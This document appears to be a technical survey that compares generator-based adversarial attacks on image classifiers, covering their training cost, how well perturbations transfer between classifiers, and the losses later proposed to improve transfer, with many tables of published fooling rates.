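This count leaves out running the classifier on the clean image during ATN training, as well as running and updating the generator. Suppose a forward pass through the classifier takes one unit of computation and the backward pass to the image takes another. A ten-step attack then takes 20 units per image. ATN training takes 3 units per example before counting the generator, which moves the break-even point to 19,200 images. If running the generator takes as much computation as running the classifier, and updating the generator's weights takes about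 two more units, each training example takes 6 units in total. The generator still has to run once for each new image, so it saves 19 units per image, and the break-even point is about 40,000 images.

The number of images at which an ATN makes up for its training also depends on the attack it is compared with. By a simple count of gradients, an ATN breaks even with a 20-step attack after 6,400 images, but with the one-step fast gradient sign method only after 128,000. Extra target labels and trial runs add to the training computation. Each trial that Baluja and Fischer used to choose their settings took 1,600 steps, a quarter of a full run.

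ATN training was also unusually short. NAG's training levelled off after 60 to 70 passes through 10,000 images, and each image needs gradients for two perturbed versions. That makes 1.2 to 1.4 million gradients, enough for a ten-step attack on 120,000 to 140,000 images. These break-even points compare only computation. Dong and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on the same classifier under the same limit, and the iterative attacks fooled it slightly more often.

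Once trained, the generators are fast. Poursaeed and colleagues report that a targeted attack on Inception-v3 takes 0.28 milliseconds per image on Titan Xp graphics cards and 4.8 milliseconds on the older Tesla K40. The first figure may be too low, because the K40 took 17 times as long as the Titan Xp cards on this task but only 4 to 7 times as long on street scenes. Street scenes took 133 to 336 milliseconds per image on the Titan Xp cards. Even 4.8 milliseconds is far less than the several minutes per image they cite for Carlini and Wagner's optimization attack, though that attack is one of the slowest available.

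AdvGAN's speed advantage depends heavily on which attack it is compared with. For 1,000 images, Xiao and colleagues measured less than 0.01 seconds for AdvGAN, 0.06 seconds for the fast gradient sign method and more than three hours for an optimization attack. If training the generator took an hour, AdvGAN would make up that time after at most about 330 images compared with the optimization attack, but only after at least 60 million compared with the fast gradient sign method. An attacker who chose AdvGAN over the fast gradient sign method would therefore have to do so for its higher success rate.

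Applying a universal pattern to an image takes almost no computation. On VGG-16, GAP's universal pattern also fooled more images than its image-dependent generator, so an attacker would gain nothing by running the generator on each image.

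## Did the perturbations fool other classifiers in the original tests?

The perturbations often fooled other classifiers, but much less reliably than they fooled the classifiers used in training. Non-targeted universal patterns usually changed the labels of half to two-thirds of images on a classifier not used in training. Targeted attacks did far worse, and in several tests they mostly failed.

### ATNs on handwritten digits

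Baluja and Fischer trained five MNIST classifiers on the same data. They trained ten generators, one per target digit, against the main classifier with β set to 0.005, then tested the altered digits on the other four classifiers without further training. The last column gives target accuracy.

| Classifier | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers | Clean accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
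| Main | two, 5×5 | two | 98.6% | 82.5% |
| Twin of the main classifier | two, 5×5 | two | 98.5% | 15.7% |
| Three 4×4 layers | three, 4×4 | two | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Three 3×3 layers | three, 3×3 | two | 99.1% | 7.7% |
| One 3×3 layer | one, 3×3 | three | 98.5% | 28.9% |

One of the other classifiers had the same architecture as the main classifier and differed only in its random initial weights, yet it was no easier to fool than the rest. The generators had apparently learned weaknesses specific to the main classifier's weights rather than its architecture. Baluja and Fischer conclude that the transformations are tied to the network used in training.

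Their transfer table appears to be mislabelled. It attributes these results to the convolutional generator with a fully connected last layer, but that design reached 77.7% at this β in the main results. The 82.5% and both accompanying ranking figures match the deconvolution design, so that is probably the one they tested.

Target accuracy doesn't count digits that the classifier gave a wrong label other than the target, but the ranking figures allow a rough estimate of how many there were. On the twin, the original label ranked second for 15.6% of all altered digits. The target label ranked first for 15.7%, and the original label ranked second in 84.7% of those cases, or 13.3% of all digits. Subtracting 13.3% from 15.6% leaves about 2.3% of digits where the original label ranked second to some other wrong label. The same calculation gives 1.7% to 2.6% for the other three classifiers. It omits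 digits whose original label fell to third place or lower, but it suggests that when an attack missed its target, the classifier usually kept its original answer.

### GAP's lopsided table

Poursaeed and colleagues tested transfer only for non-targeted universal patterns, with an L2 limit of 2,000. These are the fooling rates on ImageNet:

| Trained against | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
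| VGG-16 | 93.9% | 89.6% | 52.2% |
| VGG-19 | 88.0% | 94.9% | 49.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 31.9% | 30.6% | 79.5% |
| VGG-16 and VGG-19 together | 90.5% | 90.1% | 54.1% |

The patterns lost little effectiveness between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which share a basic design and differ mainly in depth. Patterns made for either VGG network had a fooling rate of about 50% on ResNet-152, but those made for ResNet-152 reached only about 31% on the VGG networks. Poursaeed and colleagues do not explain this difference.

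The ResNet-152 pattern transferred less well to the VGG networks than the VGG patterns did to ResNet-152, partly because it was weaker to begin with. It fooled its own classifier on 79.5% of images, compared with about 94% for the VGG patterns. But it also lost a larger share of its success, keeping only 38% to 40% on the VGG networks, while the VGG patterns kept 52% to 56% of theirs on ResNet-152.

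The older iterative method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues has the same asymmetry as GAP, but a smaller one. In the figures that Mopuri and colleagues reproduce, its VGG patterns fooled ResNet-152 on 58.0% and 63.4% of images, while its ResNet-152 pattern fooled the VGG networks on 45.5% and 47.0%.

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* reports the reverse asymmetry, with 95.4% from ResNet-152 to VGG-16 and 52.6% from VGG-16 to ResNet-152. Its generator was trained on ImageNet photographs with a different loss, so the asymmetry isn't a fixed property of the classifiers either. The iterative method had also found a stronger ResNet-152 pattern than GAP under the same limit, so GAP's 31% may partly reflect a poor training run.

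### NAG and UAN moved between classifiers more easily

Mopuri and colleagues published the largest transfer table of the early papers, which covers seven ImageNet classifiers. The attacks are again non-targeted universal patterns, but with an L-infinity limit of 10. Each row shows results for a NAG generator trained against one classifier, and the figures are average fooling rates in percent.

| Trained against | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
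|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 94.1 | 81.3 | 64.2 | 52.9 | 55.4 | 50.6 | 47.7 |
| CaffeNet | 79.3 | 96.4 | 66.7 | 50.4 | 55.1 | 52.4 | 48.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 64.8 | 70.5 | 90.4 | 56.4 | 59.1 | 63.2 | 59.2 |
| VGG-16 | 60.6 | 65.6 | 67.4 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 61.3 | 54.4 |
| VGG-19 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 74.5 | 80.6 | 83.8 | 68.8 | 65.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 47.1 | 63.4 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 52.7 | 86.6 | 66.4 |
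| ResNet-152 | 57.7 | 64.9 | 62.3 | 52.2 | 53.2 | 73.3 | 87.2 |

NAG's average fooling rate is 88.0% on the training classifier and 61.9% on the other six. For the 30 transfer pairs that also have a figure for the older iterative method, NAG averages 62.6% and the iterative method 52.3%. NAG did worse on only two pairs, both with generators trained on VGG-16. The VGG-19 generator fooled VGG-16 slightly more often than VGG-16's own generator did. That difference is within the variation between patterns, but it fits the earlier evidence that training sometimes missed the best available solution.

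Patterns from the same generator could differ considerably in how well they transferred. The standard deviation reached 8.5 points for VGG-F patterns tested on VGG-16, but never exceeded 2.8 points in the white-box results. GAP's table gives a single figure for each pair, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

Adding training images improved transfer to other classifiers about as much as it improved the white-box attack. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 50,000 images raised the ResNet-152 generator's average fooling rate on three other classifiers from 39.5% to 67.5%.

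Hayes and Danezis tested UAN on CIFAR-10, also with non-targeted patterns and an L-infinity limit. The results are error rates, and the three classifiers misclassified only 5.0% to 8.8% of clean images.

| Trained against | VGG-19 | DenseNet | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 66.6% | 55.0% | 61.2% |
| DenseNet | 54.3% | 75.0% | 64.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 51.4% | 68.1% | 85.1% |
| All three | 49.9% | 74.2% | 84.9% |

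Hayes and Danezis point out that the VGG-19 generator lost just 5.4 points when used against ResNet-101. This small drop understates the effect of transfer because ResNet-101 was the easiest of the three classifiers to fool. The generator trained against ResNet-101 reached 85.1%, which was 23.9 points higher than the VGG-19 generator's result on the same classifier. Still, every transferred attack caused errors on more than half of the images.

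### What counts as weak?

A fooling rate of 30% may be little better than that of random noise. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* reports a control with Gaussian noise. With an L-infinity limit of 10, the noise changed the predicted label on 23.6% of ImageNet validation images for VGG-19, 18.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.1% for DenseNet-121. The range was 23% to 34% at a limit of 16, and 40% to 61% at a limit of 32.

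Most of those label changes had little effect on accuracy. VGG-19's accuracy under the weakest noise was 64.7%, about 6 points below the 71.0% that Hayes and Danezis measured on clean images with their copy of the network. Noise probably changes labels most easily on images the classifier already gets wrong.

NAG's results use the same norm and limit, so the comparison is reasonably direct. NAG's lowest transfer rate to VGG-19 was 52.7%, compared with 23.6% for noise and 83.8% for the generator trained on VGG-19 itself. For ResNet-50, the corresponding rates were 50.6%, 18.1% and 86.6%. Even the least successful pattern covered nearly half the distance between noise and a white-box attack. Calling this transfer weak seems harsh by the standards of the time. The one-step gradient-sign attack, made on Inception-v3 with a limit of 16, had a success rate of 79.6% on that model and between 30%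 and 36% on three other ordinary classifiers.

GAP's ResNet-152 pattern changed 30.6% of VGG-19's labels, compared with 23.6% for noise, but its real advantage is likely to be larger than this difference suggests because the two were held to different limits. GAP's table uses an L2 limit of 2,000, while the noise control was run only with an L-infinity limit of 10, which permits an L2 norm of up to about 3,880. Noise held to GAP's limit would probably change fewer than 23.6% of the labels.

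### Choosing the label makes transfer harder

The ATN results of 8% to 29% and the GAP results of 31% to 90% measure different things. An ATN had to make a classifier it had not been trained against output one particular digit, while any wrong label counted as a success for GAP.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a contest that Google Brain ran for NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference. Entrants could neither inspect nor query the classifiers they had to fool. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best non-targeted entry succeeded 78.2% of the time and the best targeted entry 40.2%. Every targeted entry scored zero against at least one defence. One team built iterative targeted attacks on each of ten classifiers and tried them on the others. The attacks lowered accuracy but almost never produced the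 chosen label.

Those attacks were tested with 1,000 possible labels, while MNIST has ten. By the ranking estimate above, the ATNs' transfer rates would rise only to roughly 10% to 31% if any wrong label counted as a success, not counting the digits that the estimate misses. So the targeted goal explains some of the difference between the ATN and GAP results, but probably not most of it. The datasets also differ, and ATNs were trained to make the smallest change that would put the target label just ahead.

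AdvGAN's results fit the same picture. The static version of its attack on a hidden classifier, which makes the local copy only once, comes closest to a transfer test. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* gives these success rates for targeted attacks:

| Hidden classifier | Static copy | Copy updated during training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
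| MNIST, model C (same design as the copy) | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

With full access, AdvGAN had success rates of 94.7% and 99.3% on the two CIFAR-10 classifiers. A generator trained on a static copy had almost none of that success. The figures in the last column are much higher, but they come from repeatedly querying the hidden classifier, so they provide little evidence about transfer.

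Xiao and colleagues also trained generators against ordinary classifiers, then tested the generators on adversarially trained versions of the same design. The attack's success rate fell from at least 97% to between 5.6% and 18.7% on MNIST, and from at least 94% to between 13.9% and 29.5% on CIFAR-10. The defence and the new weights both hindered the attack, and the experiment can't separate their effects. AdvGAN still beat the fast gradient sign method and an optimization attack in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

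The paper's abstract also says that AdvGAN took first place in a public MNIST black-box challenge "with 92.76% accuracy". That figure is the defended classifier's accuracy under attack, so its error rate was 7.24%.

### Training against several classifiers

If a generator learns the quirks of one classifier, a possible remedy is to train it against several. Baluja and Fischer retrained their digit generators against the main classifier and the two with three convolutional layers, and left the twin and the single-layer network out of training.

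| Classifier | Trained on main only, β = 0.005 | Trained on three, β = 0.005 | Trained on three, β = 0.010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main (in training) | 82.5% | 93.6% | 89.9% |
| Three 4×4 layers (in training) | 16.1% | 88.1% | 83.9% |
| Three 3×3 layers (in training) | 7.7% | 82.7% | 78.7% |
| Twin (unseen) | 15.7% | 34.7% | 37.9% |
| One 3×3 layer (unseen) | 28.9% | 64.1% | 70.2% |

With joint training at the same β, success on both unseen classifiers more than doubled. Joint training effectively lowers β, so the gain could have come from larger changes to the digits rather than better generalization. That is less likely given the last column, where β was raised to 0.010 to penalize changes more heavily. Success fell on all three training classifiers but rose on both unseen ones. Testing the single-classifier generators at several values of β as well would have made the comparison cleaner.

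The gain was also uneven. Most of the altered digits tried on the two unseen classifiers fooled only one of them, and the twin remained hard to fool even though its exact design was in the training set.

GAP gained far less from training on a second classifier. Training on VGG-16 and VGG-19 together raised the fooling rate on ResNet-152 to 54.1%, from 52.2% with VGG-16 alone. Poursaeed and colleagues take this as a sign that training on more classifiers helps a generator generalize, but a gain of 1.9 points from one run is weak evidence. A much larger gain was also unlikely, because the generator had little new to learn from a second VGG network. A pattern made for either one already fooled the other about 90% of the time.

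Mopuri and colleagues trained one NAG generator against a more varied set of classifiers (VGG-F, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and tested it on CaffeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. Its average fooling rate on those three was 76.4%, compared with 71.3% for the best single-classifier generator, which was trained against VGG-16. In their larger transfer table, the VGG-16 generator averages only 64.4% on the same three networks, so the gain could be 5 points or 12.

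Each of the three test classifiers was also closely related to one of the training classifiers. An attacker who knew these pairings could use VGG-F's patterns against CaffeNet, VGG-16's against VGG-19 and ResNet-50's against ResNet-152, and would average 73.6%. The joint generator's main benefit is that the attacker doesn't need to know which training classifier is related to the target.

The UAN generator trained against all three CIFAR-10 classifiers fooled DenseNet and ResNet-101 about as well as generators trained against each alone, but VGG-19's error rate fell from 66.6% to 49.9%. Even generators trained without VGG-19 did better on it, with error rates of 51.4% and 54.3%. Hayes and Danezis describe the joint results as comparable to the single ones, which is true for two of the three classifiers. VGG-19 was the hardest to fool, and joint training may have favored the other two, where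 gains were easier. A larger weight on VGG-19's loss might have prevented this. Because all three classifiers were used in training, the experiment doesn't test whether joint training improves transfer.

### A generator that placed fourth of 91

The strongest early evidence that a trained generator's perturbations can fool other classifiers comes from the NIPS 2017 contest. A team from Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, entered a generator under the name iwiwi and placed fourth among 91 non-targeted attacks. The team wrote in the notes to its code, *nips17 adversarial attack*, that its basic framework was the same as the ATN's, but with a much larger network and more computing power.

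The final round used 5,000 secret images and 107 submitted defences, with perturbation limits of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255. The generator scored 76.9%, the winner, an iterative attack with momentum on eight classifiers, scored 78.2%, and the fast gradient sign baseline scored 34.6%. The generator took a median of 76 seconds per 100 images, while the other four entries in the top five took between 421 and 497 seconds.

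Unlike the 2017 ATNs, this generator had a hard limit on the perturbation, produced a separate output for each of 13 possible limits, and was trained to raise the summed loss of eight public classifiers, half of them adversarially trained. Its perturbations cancelled fine texture and added jigsaw-like shapes, which pushed classifiers towards the label "jigsaw puzzle". This label was also among the most common wrong labels for NAG's patterns on VGG-F.

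The generator is an imperfect counterexample because it also had the advantage of receiving, with each image, the gradient of an adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, the strongest public defence at the time. The attacker therefore had to run a classifier forwards and backwards once for every image, which a pure feed-forward attack avoids. Kurakin and colleagues give no result for the generator without these gradients, so it is unclear how much the gradients contributed.

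Some of the defences also used classifiers like those the generator was trained against. The second-placed defence added random resizing and padding in front of an adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, the same kind of network that had supplied the generator's gradients. The fourth-placed defence combined public adversarially trained classifiers with a smoothing filter. Entrants using iterative attacks had access to the same public networks, so the ranking is a fair comparison between attacks. But because the defences were built partly from the training classifiers, the 76.9% score is not a good estimate of the attack's success rate against an independently trained classifier.

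## Why did the perturbations transfer weakly, and which changes to training helped?

From 2019, researchers kept GAP's setup, a generator trained against a frozen classifier, but changed the loss. Most also kept the ResNet generator, so better scores usually came from the training rather than a larger network. Wang and colleagues also find that transfer from generators varies with the training objective. Each new loss came with its own explanation of why the older perturbations transferred weakly, and researchers usually used GAP as the baseline.

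### Comparing the perturbed image with the clean one

Ordinary cross-entropy depends only on the classifier's output for the perturbed image. According to *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, such a loss does not directly reward transfer because it ignores the output for the clean image. The proposed replacement, the relativistic loss, subtracts the clean image's logits, a, from the perturbed image's logits, a′, before applying the softmax:

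loss = −log r_y, where r_y = exp(a′_y − a_y) / Σₖ exp(a′ₖ − aₖ)

Here y is the correct label, and training maximises the loss, so the generator has to lower that label's score from its starting value and raise the other labels' scores from theirs.

The argument for this loss is that it produces larger gradients. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient at the correct label's logit has size 1 − p′_y, where p′_y is that label's probability on the perturbed image. Under the relativistic loss, it has size 1 − r_y. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the generator has not yet changed the image. The ordinary gradient then has size 0.1. Under the relativistic loss, every difference a′ₖ − aₖ is zero, so with 1,000 labels r_y is 0.001 and the gradient has size 0.999.

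For this logit, the relativistic gradient is always larger than the ordinary one if the classifier labelled the clean image correctly. Subtracting the clean logits then takes more from the correct label than from any other, so r_y must be smaller than p′_y. This isn't always true for images the classifier already got wrong, although the paper says it is. For example, if a classifier has two labels and the clean logits are 0 for the correct one and 2 for the other, then before any perturbation the ordinary gradient has size 0.88 and the relativistic one 0.5. An attacker can avoid the problem by using the classifier's own prediction as y.

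It is less clear that larger gradients explain better transfer. The generator's optimizer, Adam, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so making all gradients ten times larger would change little. The relative weight of each image does change, because images the classifier is sure about no longer have weak gradients, but GAP's extra logarithm already had much the same effect. The published measurements of gradient size also come from an iterative attack on 100 images, not from a generator.

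The two losses also differ in how they raise the other labels, which may matter more. Ordinary cross-entropy raises them in proportion to their current probabilities, which pushes the image towards whichever label the surrogate ranks second. The relativistic loss initially raises them all equally, so it depends less on the surrogate's ranking. Nobody seems to have tested whether this improves transfer.

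The loss itself did help in a direct test. The experiment trained one generator with each loss on a collection of paintings, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, and measured fooling rates on ImageNet photographs:

| Tested on | Cross-entropy | Relativistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 79.2% | 87.0% |
| VGG-19 | 79.0% | 85.9% |
| SqueezeNet | 69.3% | 77.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 66.5% | 75.2% |

Gains of 7 to 9 points from changing only the loss are good evidence, but they come from a single surrogate. In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, Nakka and Salzmann (2021) later compared GAP with the relativistic loss on five surrogates, again using paintings. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the relativistic loss raised the average fooling rate on the four other classifiers by 10.9 points, close to the original result. With VGG-16, the gain was 14.7 points. With Inception-v3, DenseNet-121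 and SqueezeNet, the relativistic loss did 0.2 to 1.1 points worse than GAP.

### How much of the lead over GAP came from the loss?

The 2019 paper also reports large leads over GAP in the white-box setting. With a limit of 10, its generator trained on ImageNet fooled VGG-16 on 99.8% of images, compared with the 80.8% that Poursaeed and colleagues had published for GAP. But when Nakka and Salzmann trained a GAP generator on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, it fooled VGG-16 on 99.9% of images under the same limit.

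So the relativistic loss accounted for little of the 19-point lead. GAP's original training against VGG-16 had probably converged to a poor solution, which would also explain why its image-dependent generator did worse against that model than a universal perturbation.

The results were similar for defended classifiers. The 2019 tests used three networks trained on adversarial images from several other classifiers. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a limit of 16, GAP raised their error rates by 3.8 to 5.5 percentage points. The relativistic loss raised them by 19.8 to 29.9 points when the generator trained on ImageNet, and by 33.2 to 38.9 when it trained on paintings. But on such networks, Nakka and Salzmann, using SqueezeNet as the surrogate, measured an average increase of 27.2 points for GAP and 25.6 for the relativistic loss. GAP also did slightly better against all four other defences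 they tried.

The different surrogate may explain part of this reversal, and the length of the generator's training is another likely factor. In the 2019 experiments, longer training improved transfer to an ordinary Inception ResNet v2 but reduced it to an adversarially trained version, so the attackers stopped training early when targeting defended classifiers. They also tried blurring the generator's output slightly before applying the limit. For the generator trained on ImageNet, this raised success on one defended Inception network from 55.4% to 78.6% but lowered it on an ordinary ResNet-152 from 98.1% to 91.8%. An attacker who doesn't know whether a classifier has a defence therefore can't tell which settings will work better.

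### Training on paintings and X-rays

The relativistic loss was meant mainly for attacks across image domains, where the generator trains on one kind of image and attacks classifiers trained on another. The 2019 paper's abstract reports that generators trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images fooled ImageNet classifiers up to about 99% of the time with a perturbation limit of 10. Rates that high came from attacks whose surrogate was an ImageNet classifier. For example, a generator trained on paintings against VGG-16 fooled VGG-19 on 99.0% of photographs but ResNet-152 on only 47.9%.

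A harder test used a surrogate trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays instead of an ImageNet classifier. With this surrogate, the generator trained on comics fooled ResNet-50 on 33.7% of images, and the one trained on X-rays fooled it on 22.0%. Random noise under the same limit fooled it on 18.1%, so the X-ray generator did only slightly better than noise.

The surrogate's training data therefore seem to matter more than the generator's. Nakka and Salzmann's results support this, at least for paintings. When they kept the ImageNet surrogates but trained the generator on 80,000 paintings instead of 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, GAP's average fooling rate on other classifiers fell only from 73.5% to 66.5%. Training on X-rays worked much less well. GAP then averaged 41.2% and the relativistic loss 40.6%, even with the surrogate included in the average.

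They also repeated the test with an X-ray classifier as the surrogate, training generators on paintings, comics and X-rays. The relativistic loss was designed for this situation and meant to improve on GAP, but it averaged 50.0% while GAP averaged 59.0%.

However, absolute fooling rates vary so much between papers, even for nominally the same attack, that a lead of a few points from one paper to another means very little. For a generator trained on paintings with the relativistic loss and an X-ray surrogate, Nakka and Salzmann report a 55.3% fooling rate on DenseNet-121, while the 2019 paper reports 29.0% under the same limit.

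### Pushing intermediate features apart

Nakka and Salzmann blame the use of the classifier's final output. They maximise the distance between the features of the clean image x and those of the perturbed image x̂ at a layer partway through the surrogate:

loss = ‖f_ℓ(x) − f_ℓ(x̂)‖²

Here f_ℓ(x) denotes the surrogate's activations at layer ℓ. The loss uses no labels. It trains the generator to change these activations as much as possible, and the later layers then turn the changed activations into a wrong prediction.

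Nakka and Salzmann chose the middle layers because of pictures that show what each filter responds to. In several convolutional networks (networks that slide small filters across the image), the first filters detect colours and edges, the middle ones respond to textures, and the last ones respond to whole objects. The textures look similar across networks, while the last filters differ more. According to Nakka and Salzmann, disturbing the first layers takes a larger perturbation, and attacks on the last layers work on the surrogate but transfer poorly. They tried about five blocks of layers in each surrogate and found that the best layer did not depend on which classifier they attacked afterwards, so an attacker needs to choose it only once per surrogate.

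The next table gives average fooling rates on the four classifiers other than the surrogate, for generators trained on paintings with a perturbation limit of 10.

| Surrogate | GAP | Relativistic loss | Intermediate features |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 48.0% | 62.8% | 71.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 68.0% | 78.9% | 89.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 85.3% | 84.2% | 93.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.2% | 73.0% | 88.7% |
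| SqueezeNet | 58.2% | 57.7% | 81.7% |

The feature loss transferred best from every surrogate. With ImageNet photographs as training data, it averaged 86.8%, compared with 76.5% for the relativistic loss and 73.5% for GAP. On the surrogates, all three losses reached at least 96.5%, and the feature loss was slightly behind GAP on VGG-16, so a stronger white-box attack does not explain its gain on other classifiers. This fits the idea that generators trained with the older losses had learned weaknesses specific to the surrogate.

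The amount of training data does not explain the gain either. When Nakka and Salzmann varied the number of ImageNet photographs used for training, all three methods stopped improving at around 5,000, and the feature loss performed best at every number tested.

They also tested the perturbations on object detection, in which a model finds the objects in a picture and draws a box around each one. Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when the labels are correct and the boxes are well placed. Four versions of a detector called SSD averaged 62.7% on clean images. Generators trained on comics against ImageNet classifiers, with a perturbation limit of 16, lowered this to 22.2% with GAP, 21.1% with the relativistic loss and 10.0% with the feature loss. With ImageNet photographs as training data, the scores were 14.5%, 14.4% and 9.3%. GAP's perturbations already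 transferred well to this task, and the feature loss cut the score to roughly half of GAP's when the generators were trained on comics.

Attacks using any of the three losses raised the error rate of a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with PGD by at most 6 percentage points. That network already misclassified 53.7% of clean images, which leaves less room for an increase and makes the defence unattractive in practice.

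The feature loss uses an earlier layer than GAP's loss and replaces the classification loss with a distance. Comparing layers suggests that the choice of layer matters, but it doesn't show how much of the 13-point gain over GAP comes from the layer alone.

### Where intermediate features failed

*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) also assumes that intermediate layers extract general features which different models may share. Its loss minimises the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed features, which changes the direction of the features instead of maximising the distance between them.

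Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, tested this loss and the relativistic one on four surrogates. One was a vision transformer (ViT), a network that divides the image into patches and repeatedly combines information from all of them. Averaging their published fooling rates over 12 test classifiers, with a limit of 10, gives these results:

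| Surrogate | Relativistic loss, final output | *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, intermediate layer |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 45.4% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 50.5% | 53.2% |
| DenseNet-169 | 64.3% | 54.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.6% | 26.1% |

The intermediate-layer loss transferred better than the relativistic loss with two of the four surrogates and worse with the other two, including the transformer, where it was almost 50 points behind. On Swin-B, another transformer, it fooled 8.9% of images, while the relativistic loss fooled 62.1%. The relativistic loss with the transformer as surrogate transferred better, on average, than either loss with any of the three convolutional surrogates, so the final output of one classifier can evidently be a very good training signal with the right classifier.

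Wu and colleagues think existing feature losses don't suit transformers. Each transformer layer computes three sets of vectors, called queries, keys and values, and merges them into its output. Generators that attacked the queries or keys transferred better than those that attacked the merged output. Transfer also tended to improve with the depth of the attacked layer, up to the second-to-last layer, then dropped at the last. This drop is consistent with Nakka and Salzmann's view that the last features are too specific, but for these transformers the useful features were near the end of the network rather than in the middle.

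Their own attack, dSVA, uses two transformers trained without labels. DINO learned by matching different views of the same picture, and MAE learned by filling in hidden patches. The generator changes the features of both, with extra weight on the regions the transformers attend to most.

dSVA averaged 79.5% on the 12 classifiers when trained against both DINO and MAE, but only 65.1% or 66.4% when trained against one of them. Both single-surrogate results are below the 75.6% that the relativistic loss had reached with one ordinary transformer, so much of dSVA's strength comes from combining two surrogates. An ablation still supports the choice of networks trained without labels. When Wu and colleagues put an ordinary, label-trained transformer into the same framework, the attack transferred less well to every test classifier than with DINO or MAE.

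### Matching photographs of the target label

Targeted perturbations transferred worst in the early tests. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) argue that these attacks learn one classifier's boundary around the target label, and that this boundary is different in another classifier. They instead train their generator to make the surrogate classifier respond to perturbed images as it does to real photographs of the target.

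For each target label they collected 1,300 photographs. Training pairs a perturbed image with a randomly chosen photograph of, say, a fire truck, and compares the surrogate's outputs for the two, P′ and Q. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σⱼ Pⱼ log(Pⱼ/Qⱼ), which is zero when two lists of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. Because the value depends on the order of the two lists, the loss adds both directions:

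L = KL(P′‖Q) + KL(Q‖P′)

The loss has two more terms. The first repeats the comparison for rotated, cropped, flipped or recoloured versions of the training image, so that the generator learns patterns that survive such changes. The second compares similarities within a batch, so that the similarities between perturbed images and their altered copies roughly match those between real photographs of the target. The generator's output also passes through a small blur before the program applies the limit.

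The next table gives target accuracy for ten target labels with a limit of 16. All three methods used VGG-19 with batch normalization, a type of layer that steadies training.

| Surrogate | Tested on | GAP | Relativistic loss | Distribution matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | 16.2% | 16.3% | 45.8% |
| VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | 5.9% | 5.7% | 27.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | 39.0% | 42.8% | 58.9% |
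| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 47.9% | 54.3% | 68.7% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | 58.5% | 64.6% | 78.2% |
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 71.7% | 73.6% | 81.6% |

Distribution matching performed best in every test. Results were similar with 100 target labels and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. On four other ordinary classifiers, GAP's target accuracy ranged from 47.9% to 58.1%, while distribution matching's ranged from 69.6% to 77.5%.

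The choice of surrogate model mattered at least as much as the loss. GAP's targeted perturbations transferred badly when trained against VGG-19 but reasonably well when trained against ResNet-50, which is hard to explain by a flaw in the loss alone. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, GAP hit its target 71.7% of the time on DenseNet-121, far more often than distribution matching did with VGG-19. That is not weak transfer for a method from 2017.

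All three methods transferred poorly to defended networks. With a single surrogate, each method's target accuracy was below 1% on a ResNet-50 adversarially trained to withstand changes of up to 1 out of 255.

Naseer and colleagues say that their method does not need class-boundary information, but their main results still rely on the classifier's own labels. When the surrogate is an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the "features" they compare are its 1,000 final outputs, one for each label. In practice, the method differs from GAP in having a softer goal. GAP trains its generator towards a probability of 1 for "fire truck", while this method trains it to match the classifier's outputs for real photographs of fire trucks, which may also give some probability to "tow truck". ATN training had used a soft goal for a similar reason.

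A better test of the explanation used MoCo, a network trained without labels, as the surrogate. MoCo learns no class boundaries, yet perturbations made with it caused other classifiers to predict the target label more often than those from GAP and the relativistic loss, which used surrogates trained with labels. So targeted transfer does not require class boundaries in the surrogate. It is less clear whether GAP transferred weakly because it relied on them.

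Naseer and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a VGG-16 trained on artistically restyled photographs as the test classifier. The matching loss alone achieved more than twice the target accuracy of either GAP or the relativistic loss. Adding the blur improved accuracy further, the altered training images produced another large increase, and the similarity term added a little more.

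Training with the altered images raised the method's average on an ordinary VGG-16 from 63.5% to 78.8%. The result rose from 43.9% to 94.9% for the target "hippopotamus", but only from 56.5% to 56.7% for "grey owl". GAP and the relativistic loss, both trained without altered images, reached 58.5% and 64.6% on VGG-19, a closely related network. On ordinary classifiers, much of the method's lead may therefore come from the altered images rather than the matching loss.

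*Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (2021) instead attributes weak transfer to fitting each image separately, which overfits both the image and the surrogate. It argues that a generator, by contrast, must find patterns that work across its whole training set. On this view, using a generator helps targeted transfer, which is consistent with GAP's good results from ResNet-50.

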